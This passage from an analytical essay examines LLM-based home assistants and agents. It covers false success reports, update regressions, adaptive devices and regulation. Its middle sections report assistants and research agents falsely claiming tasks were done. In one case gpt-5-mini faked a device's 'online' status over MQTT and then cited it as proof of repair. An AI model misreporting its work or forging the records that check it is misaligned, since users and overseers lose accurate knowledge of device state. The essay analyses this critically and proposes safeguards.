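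The old assistants also failed. A TidBITS writer trusted the old Siri only with lights, timers, reminders and music, and was "unsurprised—but annoyed" when it missed a command, got part of it wrong or responded inappropriately (*Apple Delays More Personalized Siri*, 2025). Gizmodo's reviewer pointed out that people had already complained about slow and inaccurate responses before language models. A Consumer Reports reviewer found that the old Alexa had become so much buggier that they began moving their whole home to another system a couple of years before Alexa+ arrived.

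If the old assistants were getting worse, how their replacements compare depends on which year's version people remember. Someone who compares Gemini with the Google Assistant of 2026 may judge it more favourably than someone who remembers the Assistant of 2022. Some of the Reddit users Steele quotes believed that Google had deliberately weakened Assistant to make people switch. Google did remove features from it in 2024 and 2025. It said the 2024 removals would let it concentrate on quality and reliability, while Steele describes the 2025 removals as aimed at moving devices to Gemini. Neither set of removals shows that Google deliberately made the remaining commands less reliable.

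On this evidence, I think the new assistants were very likely less dependable at routine commands when they launched than the ones they replaced. Independent reviewers, including some who liked the new assistants, found the same functions failing on different companies' products. Tuohy, for example, had named Alexa+ the smart home software pick of the year. By the end of 2026, Google's assistant had probably improved, at least in speed, while Apple's users were making the same early complaints that Amazon's and Google's users had made. The size of the drop in dependability is unknown for every assistant.

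### Who gained

Many people were never good at using the old assistants. The reliability Tuohy praised depended on saying the right words, which in a household with many devices meant remembering a lot of names. The new assistants accept looser wording and can take several instructions at once, which even Gizmodo's unimpressed reviewer counted as an advantage. Tuohy found it far easier to set up a routine by talking to Alexa+ than by using the app, although the routine might not run reliably afterwards.

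The change can affect two people differently. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the old assistant carries out 99% of correctly worded commands and no others, while the new one carries out 96% of commands however the user words them.

| User | Old assistant succeeds | New assistant succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the right words | 99% | 96% |
| Uses the right words four times in five | 79% | 96% |

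The first user now has four times as many failures and will say that Amazon or Google broke a working product. The second user has about a fifth as many as before. In this example, anyone who got the words right less than 97% of the time would have fewer failures with the new system. Long-time users who write reviews and post on smart home forums are probably more like the first user, so their complaints may be accurate but unrepresentative of the public as a whole.

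The second user could be someone who forgets device names, has trouble speaking, or is a guest in the house. These people seem likely to have gained the most, but the evidence is thin. A November 2026 study of adults with Down syndrome looked at the older Alexa, so it can't show whether the newer one suits them better. The complaints about accents that Stinson collected also suggest that a more flexible assistant does not help people whose speech it fails to recognise.

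The table doesn't show how easily people can learn from the failures. Learning is harder if the new assistant's failures (4%) are scattered across all commands. The second user might still prefer the new assistant, since only people who knew the phrases could predict when the old one would fail.

Jain told Tuohy that the new technology will never be as accurate as the old at simple commands, so people must ask whether high accuracy plus a wider range of abilities is worth more than "a 100 percent accurate non-probabilistic model". This is the right comparison, but it overstates the accuracy of the old assistants, which were not 100% accurate in practice. "Never" also looks too strong a year later, because the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* rarely changed its answer between tries.

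Whether the new abilities make up for occasional failures depends on the task as well as the person. For a bedtime story or a vague request about the lighting, an occasional odd result does little harm, and the old assistants could hardly manage such requests anyway. For an alarm, the new abilities add almost nothing, and a single failure can make someone miss a flight. Siri's users can go back to the old version if they prefer it, but owners of Google's speakers can keep Assistant only until August 2027.

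## When the device gives a false account of what it did

Users correct their mental model of a device by comparing what they expected with what it did, so they can learn from a missed alarm or an unlit hall only if they find out what happened. They can see for themselves whether a lamp in front of them is on, but for a heater in another room or a front door several miles away, they depend on the assistant's report. Even when they can see that the lamp stayed off, they may need the assistant to tell them why.

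### Fixed messages and composed replies

When Google Assistant passes a command to a washing machine, the manufacturer's server replies with a success message or an error code, and each error code has its own spoken sentence. Google's *Errors and exceptions* pairs the code "deviceDoorOpen" with a sentence telling the user to close the door and try again. Other codes cover an empty tank, a full dust bag or a jammed lock. The same code produces the same sentence however the user worded the command, so people can learn what each sentence means and check the cause.

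Fixed messages can still be unhelpful. Some of Google's indicate only that something went wrong, like the "Invalid Entry" message that puzzled 737 pilots. A manufacturer can also send the wrong code. But a faulty rule usually produces the same wrong code each time, so users can learn to discount it.

A language model can compose a plausible explanation for a failure whether or not its input contains the real cause. Alexa+ was right that it couldn't run Tuohy's coffee machine routine, but it gave "a different excuse almost every time", according to the article on Digitpatrox. The article doesn't list the excuses, and some may have been correct. But people test an explanation by fixing the named fault and trying again. If the next failure comes with a new explanation, they can't tell whether they have found a second fault or the assistant made up the first one.

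SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* describes a week with Gemini for Home soon after its launch. About a quarter of the time, a command to turn on the lights did nothing, and the assistant often insisted that it had worked. When the reviewer objected, it sometimes replied that the lights weren't smart lights. The reviewer knew this was false because the assistant had controlled the same lights at other times, but someone installing them for the first time might have returned them.

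In September 2026, dozens of smartwatch owners described a similar fault on Reddit. Gemini told them it had carried out commands to lights, air conditioners and vacuum cleaners when nothing had happened (McNeal, 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*). The assistant still worked on phones and speakers, which helped owners trace the fault to the watch, but only after they had noticed it. Google then said it had fixed the problem. *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reported that Gemini had also begun refusing smart home commands in some people's cars. The refusals were annoying, but those drivers at least knew they had to find another way to control their devices.

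Google has corrected some false explanations one at a time. In April 2026, it announced that it had fixed cases in which Gemini wrongly reported that a user's list or note did not exist (Google, 2026). Later that month, it changed its app to show when an expired account link made a device appear offline. The second change is the more useful example for other devices because it shows users a cause they can fix.

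### What users can learn from each error

An assistant can get the action wrong, the report wrong, or both. Suppose someone asks for the ceiling light in a kitchen that also has a counter light, then leaves the room.

| Error | What happens | What the user concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action, true report | The counter light comes on, and the assistant reports that the counter light is on | "It misunderstood me" |
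| Right action, false report | The ceiling light comes on, and the assistant reports that it couldn't turn it on | "That command doesn't work" |
| Wrong action, false report | The counter light comes on, and the assistant reports that the ceiling light is on | "That command works" |

Users can learn from a device's wrong action if the device reports it accurately. They can rephrase the request, and if the same phrase keeps turning on the counter light by mistake, they will stop using that phrase.

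A false report of failure may lead people to abandon a command that works, or to repeat it. Repeating "ceiling light on" does no harm, and Google's fixed message for a light that is already on would reveal the mistake. But repeating "make it two degrees warmer" would raise the temperature by four degrees instead of two.

When the assistant takes the wrong action but reports success, the user's understanding of the device gets worse with practice. The user counts each failure as a success and has no reason to check. The airline pilots who missed a mode change were better off in this respect, because no display showed them that the mode was unchanged.

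*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such failures in language model agents, puts the distinction formally. Let φ_exec be 1 if the record of what the agent did shows that it completed the task, and 0 if not. Let φ_report be 1 if its final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful, in the paper's sense, when

φ_exec < φ_report.

Agents also sometimes complete a task without reporting it as complete. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro left only four completed tasks unreported.

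The formula covers only whether the agent finished the task, not the coffee machine's problem, which was giving a false reason for a failure it reported.

### How often agents claim success falsely

No one seems to have published a rate of false reports for Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI. In the closest large study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations handled by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The simulation's database showed whether each task had succeeded. Agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these cases (36%), the agent's last message claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that did not exist. In 753 it admitted failure or handed over to a person, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous.

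These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a claim of success was false. An agent in this test failed 17.5% of the time. If all the successful conversations ended with a claim of success, about 7% of claims were false, or 11% if the ambiguous messages also count. A claim of success was therefore informative, but not reliable enough for anything important.

False claims made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

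False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% of those in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This might mean agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome. But Advani warns that the telecom tasks differed in other ways too, and they produced only 15 false claims.

Advani also asked other language models to read the conversations and judge whether the agent had succeeded. A score of 0.5 means the judge could not tell false successes from real ones, and 1 means it always could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, when Advani hid the agent's closing message. Confident wording made the judges more likely to accept a task as complete, whether or not it was. A second model that reads the first one's account is therefore a poor substitute for checking the state of the device.

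### Nine models in a power cut

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested home control more directly in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*. They connected nine language models to Home Assistant, gave them more than 90 tools, and had each one manage a home of simulated devices before, during and after a power cut. The home's electric car could serve as a backup battery.

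The agents had four hours' warning of the power cut, one hour's warning or none. Before the cut, they were supposed to charge the car. During it, they had to keep critical devices such as medical equipment running while saving enough charge for the family to drive away. When the power returned, devices came back in random states: off, at the wrong setting or unreachable. The agents had to restore each device to its earlier state, starting with the critical ones, and report what they had fixed and what was still broken. Every run included at least one fault.

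The researchers tested each of the nine models on 15 combinations of starting charge, faults and reconnection delays, at each of the three warning times. They ran every case twice, once with a prompt they had written and once with a version that a program called GEPA had rewritten to improve results, for a total of 810 runs.

The researchers scored preparation as the charge the agent added to the car divided by the most it could have added. During the cut, they measured the share of critical devices' power demand that the agent met, the charge left in the car, and how often the agent had devices' status right. Afterwards, they measured the share of faults it had fixed. The table gives averages for the original prompt across all three warning times.

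| Model | Critical demand met | Car battery left | Device status correct | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 93% | 15% | 97% | 96% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 84% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| gemma-4-31b | 96% | 8% | 84% | 82% |
| gpt-5-mini | 96% | 16% | 99% | 81% |
| gemma-4-26b-a4b | 93% | 9% | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 7% | 86% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 7% | 75% | 37% |
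| mistral-small-3.2-24b | 93% | 7% | 67% | 30% |
| gpt-5-nano | 93% | 6% | 39% | 20% |

Most models kept critical devices running about equally well, but they differed greatly in how well they tracked and repaired the state of the home. The family needed 30% charge to evacuate. With the original prompt, only three models left that much on average, and only with four hours' warning.

With the rewritten prompt, six models saved more of the car's charge but met less of the critical demand. For qwen3.8-27b, the charge left rose from 20% to 28%, while the critical demand met fell from 84% to 62%. As with *HomeBench*, the household would never see the instructions that caused this change.

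The status column is the study's closest measure of false reports, but it covers only the period during the cut. The repairs came afterwards, so the column can't show how often an agent claimed a repair it had not made. The agents' logs are better evidence of that.

In one run with four hours' warning, gpt-oss-120b identified that it should charge the car, but wrote that it could not do so "without a discovered tool for setting number entities", even though that tool was on its list. A user who believed this would conclude that the home's software couldn't control the charger, and might never ask again.

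After another power cut, the same model reported that the charger was off and that this was "the intended pre-outage condition". It had relied on its own earlier notes instead of looking up the device's history. Checking the report against those notes would not have revealed the mistake, because the notes contained it too.

The most troubling case involved gpt-5-mini, one of the better performers. When a television's smart plug did not reconnect, the model marked it as "online" by sending a message over MQTT, the system that the simulated devices used to report their status. It later used that status as proof that the plug was working. Home Assistant would have shown the disconnected plug as online to the user and to every automation that depended on it. The paper doesn't report whether the scoring counted this plug as repaired. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez point out that a false status like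 this would be more serious for a medical device or a security camera.

Other agents called tools that didn't exist, shut off the fridge, or treated the disaster alert as a software bug to report. The researchers give examples but no counts, so it isn't clear how common each failure was.

The researchers describe their models as medium to large, but most are small or mid-sized by late-2026 standards, and the study included none of that year's leading models. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the best available assistants, though they may be more relevant to home systems that use small models for speed or privacy. The researchers recommend qwen3.8-27b partly because it needs only about 14 GB of memory and can keep working on battery power when the internet is down.

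### Whether a fluent voice makes false reports more convincing

People might believe a false report more readily if the device speaks well. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 either read a simulated language model's answers or both read and heard them. Those who also heard the answers rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate. Participants also gave higher ratings of accuracy and lower ratings of risk when the system called itself "I" instead of "the system", but only in one context.

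This supports the idea that a voice adds credibility, but it doesn't show that the effect extends to device control, because the participants rated information and did not have to decide whether a door was locked. The older assistants also had voices, and some called themselves "I", so neither feature can explain why people might trust the new ones more. The new assistants differ most obviously in being able to discuss a failure at length and answer objections. Vafa and colleagues' work suggests that people would take this as a sign of competence at simpler tasks too. Testing this would require giving people false device reports, some in fixed wording and some in fluent wording, and comparing how many people checked the device.

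### Reading back the device's state

A read-back is a report of what the device did, based on its measured state. After sending the command, the software reads the device's current state, compares it with what the user requested, and builds the reply from the result. "The counter light is on" is more informative than "done" because the user can notice if the assistant misunderstood the request. Read-back doesn't prevent a wrong action, but it replaces a false report of one with a true report, which the user can learn from. To stop an assistant from unlocking the wrong door, designers need a preview or confirmation beforehand.

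Designers can easily leave out a final status check, as the instructions that *SMH-Bench* gives its models show. In the worked example, the user wants a fan set to high speed. The model checks the fan's status, turns it on if necessary, sets the speed and replies without checking the status again.

A server's success message may not be based on a measurement of the device either. In guidance for device makers, Google explains that it stops timing a command when the manufacturer's server acknowledges it, which may be before the device changes state. Google also stores a copy of each device's state, which can be wrong, and uses it to answer users' questions. In one example log from the guidance, an outlet's stored state is "on", but a live query shows that it is off. The stored report is more than a year old.

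Google wants manufacturers to keep stored states at least 99.5% accurate. At 99.5%, someone who checked 20 device states a day would get a wrong answer about once every ten days. For a lock or an oven, querying the device directly is safer, though it takes longer. Even a direct query is limited by what the device can measure. A smart plug can report that it is supplying power, but not that the lamp plugged into it has a dead bulb.

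The faked television plug also suggests that an agent shouldn't be able to write to the status record that the software uses to check its work. Ordinary permissions can enforce this regardless of how good the model is.

Read-back reports what happened but not why. A simple rule can explain some failures. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) describes a checker that tests each action a model proposes in three steps: whether the room exists, whether the device is in that room, and whether the device can do what the action requires. If any step fails, the checker returns a standard error. If the designer also recorded which step failed, the user could get a specific and correct explanation, and the assistant would not have to guess whether a lamp was a smart lamp.

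These checks depend on an accurate device registry, and they can't detect a fault inside the device. They would have confirmed that the coffee machine existed and could make coffee, and read-back would have confirmed that it hadn't made any. If the water tank was empty, Tuohy could have learned this only from the machine's own error code.

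## When the device changes after its user has learned it

A user who gets an accurate report after each command gradually learns which phrases work and what each one does. This knowledge goes out of date if the device changes. The maker may replace the software, often overnight and without asking. The device may also adjust itself to its user, as a thermostat does when it builds a heating schedule from how people turn its dial.

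### Better on average, worse for existing users

Suppose a maker tests two versions of an assistant on the same 1,000 commands. The old version handles 900 of them and the new one handles 940.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Errors have fallen from 10% to 6%, so the maker can truthfully advertise an improvement. But for a user who had settled on the 900 working commands, the success rate drops from 100% to 94.4%. If they give 20 commands a day, spread evenly over the 900, about one a day now fails. This user benefits little from the 90 commands that have started working, because they stopped trying them long ago.

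The 50 broken commands are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Papers divide the number of negative flips by different totals, so their percentages are hard to compare. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the term in image recognition, divides by all cases, which gives 5% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 5.6%. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, also report negative flips as a share of the new version's errors, which here is 50 out of 60, or 83%.

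Bansal and colleagues had already proposed a compatibility score in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

In the example, this is 850/900, or 0.944, but a compatibility score means little without the new version's accuracy. A version that handles 940 commands would score 0.933 even if all 60 of its errors fell on commands that used to work. If its errors had nothing to do with what the old version could do, its expected score would be 0.94. The new assistant has therefore kept hardly any more of the old one's successes than an unrelated assistant of the same accuracy would have.

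Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if it introduces no new errors, and locally compatible with a user if it introduces none in the cases where that user trusts the system. Most households rely on far fewer than 900 commands. If the 50 flips are spread randomly across the 900 commands, someone who relies on two commands has an 11% chance of losing at least one, and someone who relies on 20 has a 69% chance. The real risk for common commands is probably lower, since makers test those most.

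### What incompatible updates did to people

Bansal and colleagues also tested updates in their assembly-line game. Each worker played 150 rounds, and halfway through, the researchers raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI adviser, from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin's errors followed the same rule as before. For others, the rule became narrower, such as failing on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so Marvin was still right wherever it had been right before. For the rest, Marvin made new errors.

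Workers who met new errors scored lower than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin throughout, while those with the narrower rule scored higher. The scores settled again once people relearned when to trust Marvin, so part of the harm was temporary. The harm also depended on the game's steep penalty for accepting bad advice. With a bedroom lamp, where a failure wastes a few seconds, the extra accuracy might well be worth some relearning.

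The researchers also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. More data made the classifiers better at ranking people by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

The lowest compatibility score, 0.40, is suspicious. If the old classifier was right at least half the time, the new one was right at most 70% of the time, which is not obviously an improvement. The paper measures improvement by how well a classifier ranks cases, which does not depend on its cutoff between yes and no. Some of the incompatibility may have come from a change in that cutoff.

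To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues changed what the training penalises:

*L*꜀ = *L* + *λ* · *D*

*L* is the usual penalty for errors. *D* is the same penalty, but counted only on examples the old version got right, and *λ* sets the weight of *D*. At *λ* = 0, training ignores the old version. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

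### How often updates break things

Cai and colleagues, several of them at Amazon, gave the example of a virtual assistant that stops understanding a user's favourite way of asking about traffic. They measured this kind of loss on requests about navigation and events. Moving to a larger language model raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.0%, but 3.3% of requests went from right to wrong. Someone who used only the requests that worked before the change would have lost about 4% of them. These negative flips made up about a quarter of the new model's errors, compared with 83% in the much harsher worked example.

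An update can introduce new errors without improving the model. In a separate task, analysing the grammar of sentences, Cai and colleagues retrained the same model on the same data from a different random starting point. Between 3.4% and 3.7% of sentences went from fully right to wrong.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect when Meta's Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, with each retrained for a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, which hid the fact that 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong and about as many must have gone the other way.

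Newer models show the same problem. Sheng and Lu found negative flips in updates released up to April 2025. They had turned off random sampling, so the flips came from the change of model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of language models that judge search results, calls simply swapping in a newer model "fundamentally flawed". It also reports far more regressions with one set of instructions than with another. The maker of a home assistant may therefore need to rewrite the assistant's hidden instructions whenever it changes the model.

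*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes this happening to a product. The company Tursio had tuned the instructions for its business search tool until every test passed on GPT-4-32k. With the same instructions, 98% of the tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Since all of them had passed before, those pass rates are also compatibility scores. The tests exposed these failures to Tursio's engineers, but a test suite can catch failures only in the requests somebody thought to include.

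None of these studies measured Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI across an update. One reason to expect the problem to shrink is that negative flips can never outnumber the new version's errors. If a new assistant handles 99.5% of household commands, the update can have broken at most 0.5% of them. The best model in *Humanity's First Exam* already made few mistakes, so a successor that is at least as accurate could fail only a few of the questions the older model got right.

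### Keeping what already worked

A maker can train the new version to copy the old one where the old one was right. *Regression-Free Model Updates for Spoken Language Understanding* (Caciolai, Weber and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Amazon's Alexa division, applies a version of this called focal distillation. Training adds a penalty when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's, with more weight on examples the old model handled correctly.

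They tested it on a public collection of about 16,000 assistant requests. Negative flips fell by 28% when the software sorted requests into broad domains, such as music, and by 34% when it identified the specific intent. But the method also lowered accuracy somewhat. For every 1,000 requests, domain sorting avoided six negative flips but made about seven more errors in total, while intent recognition avoided eight flips and made about four more errors. Many of these differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, so the actual trade-off could be better or worse than these figures suggest.

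The method cut domain flips by 55% on Amazon's own English requests, with no loss of accuracy, but by only 9% on its German requests. The two German versions were trained on the same data, so their flips came from randomness in training. The tests also show that retraining could break familiar requests even on the older assistants.

Cai and colleagues did not change how the new model was trained. They had it generate ten interpretations of each request, then used the one the old model rated most likely. On assistant requests, this cut the share of errors caused by negative flips by 73% on average and slightly raised accuracy, but the maker has to keep running both models.

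Echterhoff and colleagues avoided this by training a small add-on for the new model. During training, they pulled the add-on's wrong predictions towards the old model's and its right ones towards the new model's. In the Llama update, negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of answers, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The method helped much less when the new model was far more accurate than the old one, and in one update it slightly increased flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead blends the weights of the old and new networks. Caciolai and colleagues mention that it reportedly did better than focal distillation at recognising intents.

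Adding new abilities to a model can make its old ones worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that have to learn extra categories. With ordinary training on the ImageNet collection, the error rate on the original categories rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, because the classifier had more wrong answers to choose from. The paper's method gives the new categories an advantage during training and removes it afterwards, which forces the network to separate the original categories more clearly. It also trains the network to copy correct answers from both the old model and a new model trained in the ordinary way. The best variant cut negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, from 9.15% to 6.02%. Similarly, an assistant that gains a shopping feature might start sending "add a light"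 to the shop instead of the lamp settings.

Sending risky requests back to the old model would be simpler, but it requires knowing which requests are risky. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips from measures such as the new model's confidence. On a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on one multiple-choice test when they included only questions the old model had answered correctly. In actual use, nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, only one of the three updates they discuss showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points.

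All these methods try to preserve correct behaviour. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that makers should also keep mistakes consistent when they can't fix them, because users learn to work around them. Fixing a mistake can cause trouble too. Suppose "desk lamp on" has always lit the floor lamp, and the household now says it to turn on the floor lamp. An update that corrects the error will count as an improvement on every measure above, but the household's command will no longer turn on the floor lamp.

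### Whether people notice an update

Researchers can count negative flips because they have both versions, but a user has only one at a time and may not know that it has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice. They asked 252 online participants to find matches for portraits from the American Civil War with the help of face recognition. Each participant did eight searches, each with a 2017 or 2021 model picked at random. From the second search on, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search.

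Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed only 48.9% of the time, even though the old model returned 378 results on average, the new one returned 20, and the interface showed the number of results. They noticed 57% of the changes, but when the model had stayed the same, they correctly said so in only 38% of cases.

Mohanty and colleagues interpret this as people being better at spotting change than continuity. But participants who had just used the same model twice called it different 62% of the time, more often than when it had changed. They seem to have tended to answer "different" and been unable to detect a switch. Searches usually used a new portrait, so the results would have looked different whether or not the model had changed. Participants relied on how accurate the model had seemed, and neither the number of results nor the waiting time helped them.

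People still adapted to the model they had. With the new model, they scrolled through about 12 fewer results, spent 17 seconds less on each search and were more willing to declare a match. They rated it as more accurate without knowing which model they were using. But the share of true matches they found rose only from 56% to 63%. With either model, about 81% of the matches they declared were correct. Participants who merely believed the model had switched behaved almost exactly as before.

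The second study took place on Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old photographs, which had added the new model alongside the old one. Ten regular users, who could switch between the models with a button, each investigated ten photos over two weeks and kept a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both for the other 19. Some liked the short list of results, while others enjoyed searching a long one.

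These users knew which of the two models was new, but they still disagreed about how the models differed. One thought the new model could read writing on the photographs. Some found the old model slower, though both took the same time. The website had told them only that a new model was available, which was evidently not enough to give them a shared or accurate understanding of the differences.

A household is more likely to notice when "hall light on" stops working, because it repeats the same command in the same hall. The portrait experiment is more relevant to varied requests, such as asking for a cosier living room, where the user has no fixed result to compare against. It also suggests that people who complain about an update may sometimes be reacting to a run of poor results from a version that hasn't changed.

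### Devices that learn their users

The Nest thermostat, first sold in 2011, changes its behavior without an update from its maker. It builds a heating schedule from the adjustments people make and uses sensors to infer whether anyone is home. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest, ten of whom also kept diaries for three weeks.

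The participants liked the Nest overall, but found its learning less useful and intuitive than they had expected. The Nest could detect what people did but not why. If someone turns up the heat for a day because a child is sick, the thermostat may treat the change as a lasting preference. People also struggled to work out how the Nest operated, and some developed workarounds.

Turning the dial on a learning thermostat sets the temperature, as it does on an ordinary one, but also affects the temperature on future days, which the user doesn't see at the time. Bill, who used his thermostat like a gas pedal, might have had particular trouble with this. A learning thermostat could have built into its schedule both the high settings he chose and the later ones he turned it down to, so his habit would have changed the results his theory relied on.

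Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark an adjustment as an exception, so that the thermostat would not learn from it. They also suggested that the device should show how it works during ordinary use, since few people will study a thermostat, and that it should require only brief, limited attention.

Designers of insulin pumps have taken away more of the user's control. People with type 1 diabetes who use a conventional pump program it with a background rate of insulin, how much insulin they need for a given amount of carbohydrate, and how far one unit lowers their blood sugar. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2023, starts with only the user's weight and works out doses from the readings of a continuous glucose sensor. Users announce each meal as about their usual size, larger or smaller. They can choose a slightly higher or lower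 glucose target, but they can't program the rates or order a particular dose.

Users can't easily foresee the dose, because the amount of insulin for a "usual" dinner depends on what happened after earlier dinners. The same button may deliver a different amount in June than in March. Someone who announces a meal and then skips it gets unneeded insulin and may also give the algorithm misleading information.

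Even so, users did well in the main trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022). It assigned 219 people to the device and 107 to their usual care for 13 weeks. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous few months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. There were 17.7 events of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase in this rare and dangerous event.

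People don't need to predict everything a device does. The iLet's users gave up predicting the dose and got steadier blood sugar, which they cared about more. Similarly, a thermostat's owner wants to know how warm the room will be, not when the furnace will run. But when something goes wrong, a person who has never set the doses has less basis for judging whether one is mistaken. Users of the Omnipod 5, another adaptive pump, can fall back on a manual mode that runs on background rates they have programmed.

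The iLet's published dosing methods are control equations, not a neural network. A controller can adapt with a rule as simple as this invented one:

next dose = this dose + 0.2 × (insulin the meal turned out to need − this dose)

If the dinner dose starts at 6 units and dinner keeps needing 10, the dose after three dinners will be about 8. An engineer can print this rule in the manual and check it for unsafe results. The rule is also deterministic, since the same history always gives the same dose. But the device's state now includes weeks of the user's history, which nobody can remember. Users could therefore find a neural network that never changes after sale easier to learn than an adaptive thermostat with a few lines of hand-written code.

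### Notices, staged releases and going back

Guidelines for designing AI products advise makers to tell users when a system changes. The diary study suggests that announcing a "new model" does little. Mohanty and colleagues cite research by Haney and Furman in which unclear update notices confused people with smart homes. A more useful notice would name the commands whose results will change. A maker could find these by running a household's recent commands through both versions in a simulation and comparing the results, which would measure local compatibility directly. The maker would have to keep a record of the commands, which some people won't want. If the model samples its outputs randomly, the maker would also have to run each command several times to separate the effect of the update from ordinary variation.

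In a staged release, the maker gives the new version to a small share of users first. Suppose an assistant has ten million households and the maker starts with 1% of them. If each household gives 20 commands a day, that makes two million a day, so even a request that makes up one in 100,000 commands will come up about 20 times a day. But if the assistant reports success when nothing has happened, the log will look normal, and the maker will miss the failure unless it also checks the device's state or notices people repeating themselves. During a staged release, two friends may also get different results from the same words on the same model of speaker, as pilots did when their airline ran three versions of the flight software.

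An option to go back protects people from flips that the maker missed. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots and found a backlash when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5, followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. Opinion of Gemini for Home also improved after Google's monthly fixes. Neither recovery shows that people's old habits worked again, since some people may have learned new ones or left. Reddit users also lean critical, with 38% of posts negative and 20% positive.

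Going back to the old version becomes less useful as the user learns the new one. In the worked example, someone who has learned all 940 commands of the new version would lose 90 of them, nearly 10%, by going back. An old version may also lack security fixes, so makers would do better to release those separately from changes to the model. Then a household could keep a familiar assistant without leaving its door lock open to attack. Drivers also have to relearn their cars after updates, and they can't safely experiment to find out what has changed.

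Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a company must notify customers in advance of any change to a digital service that more than slightly harms their use of it. Customers can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified version. The rule covers separate apps and subscriptions, but not software that comes as part of a product such as a speaker.

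### Rules on change after sale

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would make frequent model updates impractical. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without applying again.

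In its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, the FDA asks that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing part includes the criteria an update must meet, and the release part covers how the manufacturer will tell users about it. A manufacturer could include a compatibility score in its criteria, though the guidance doesn't prescribe one. For example, it could reject any update that breaks more than a fixed share of the cases the old version handled correctly. A plan covers changes to the algorithm itself, not the iLet's daily adjustment to its user, which is part of how the cleared device works.

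Makers of lamps and speakers need no such approval, so the law mostly deals with them after someone has been harmed. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

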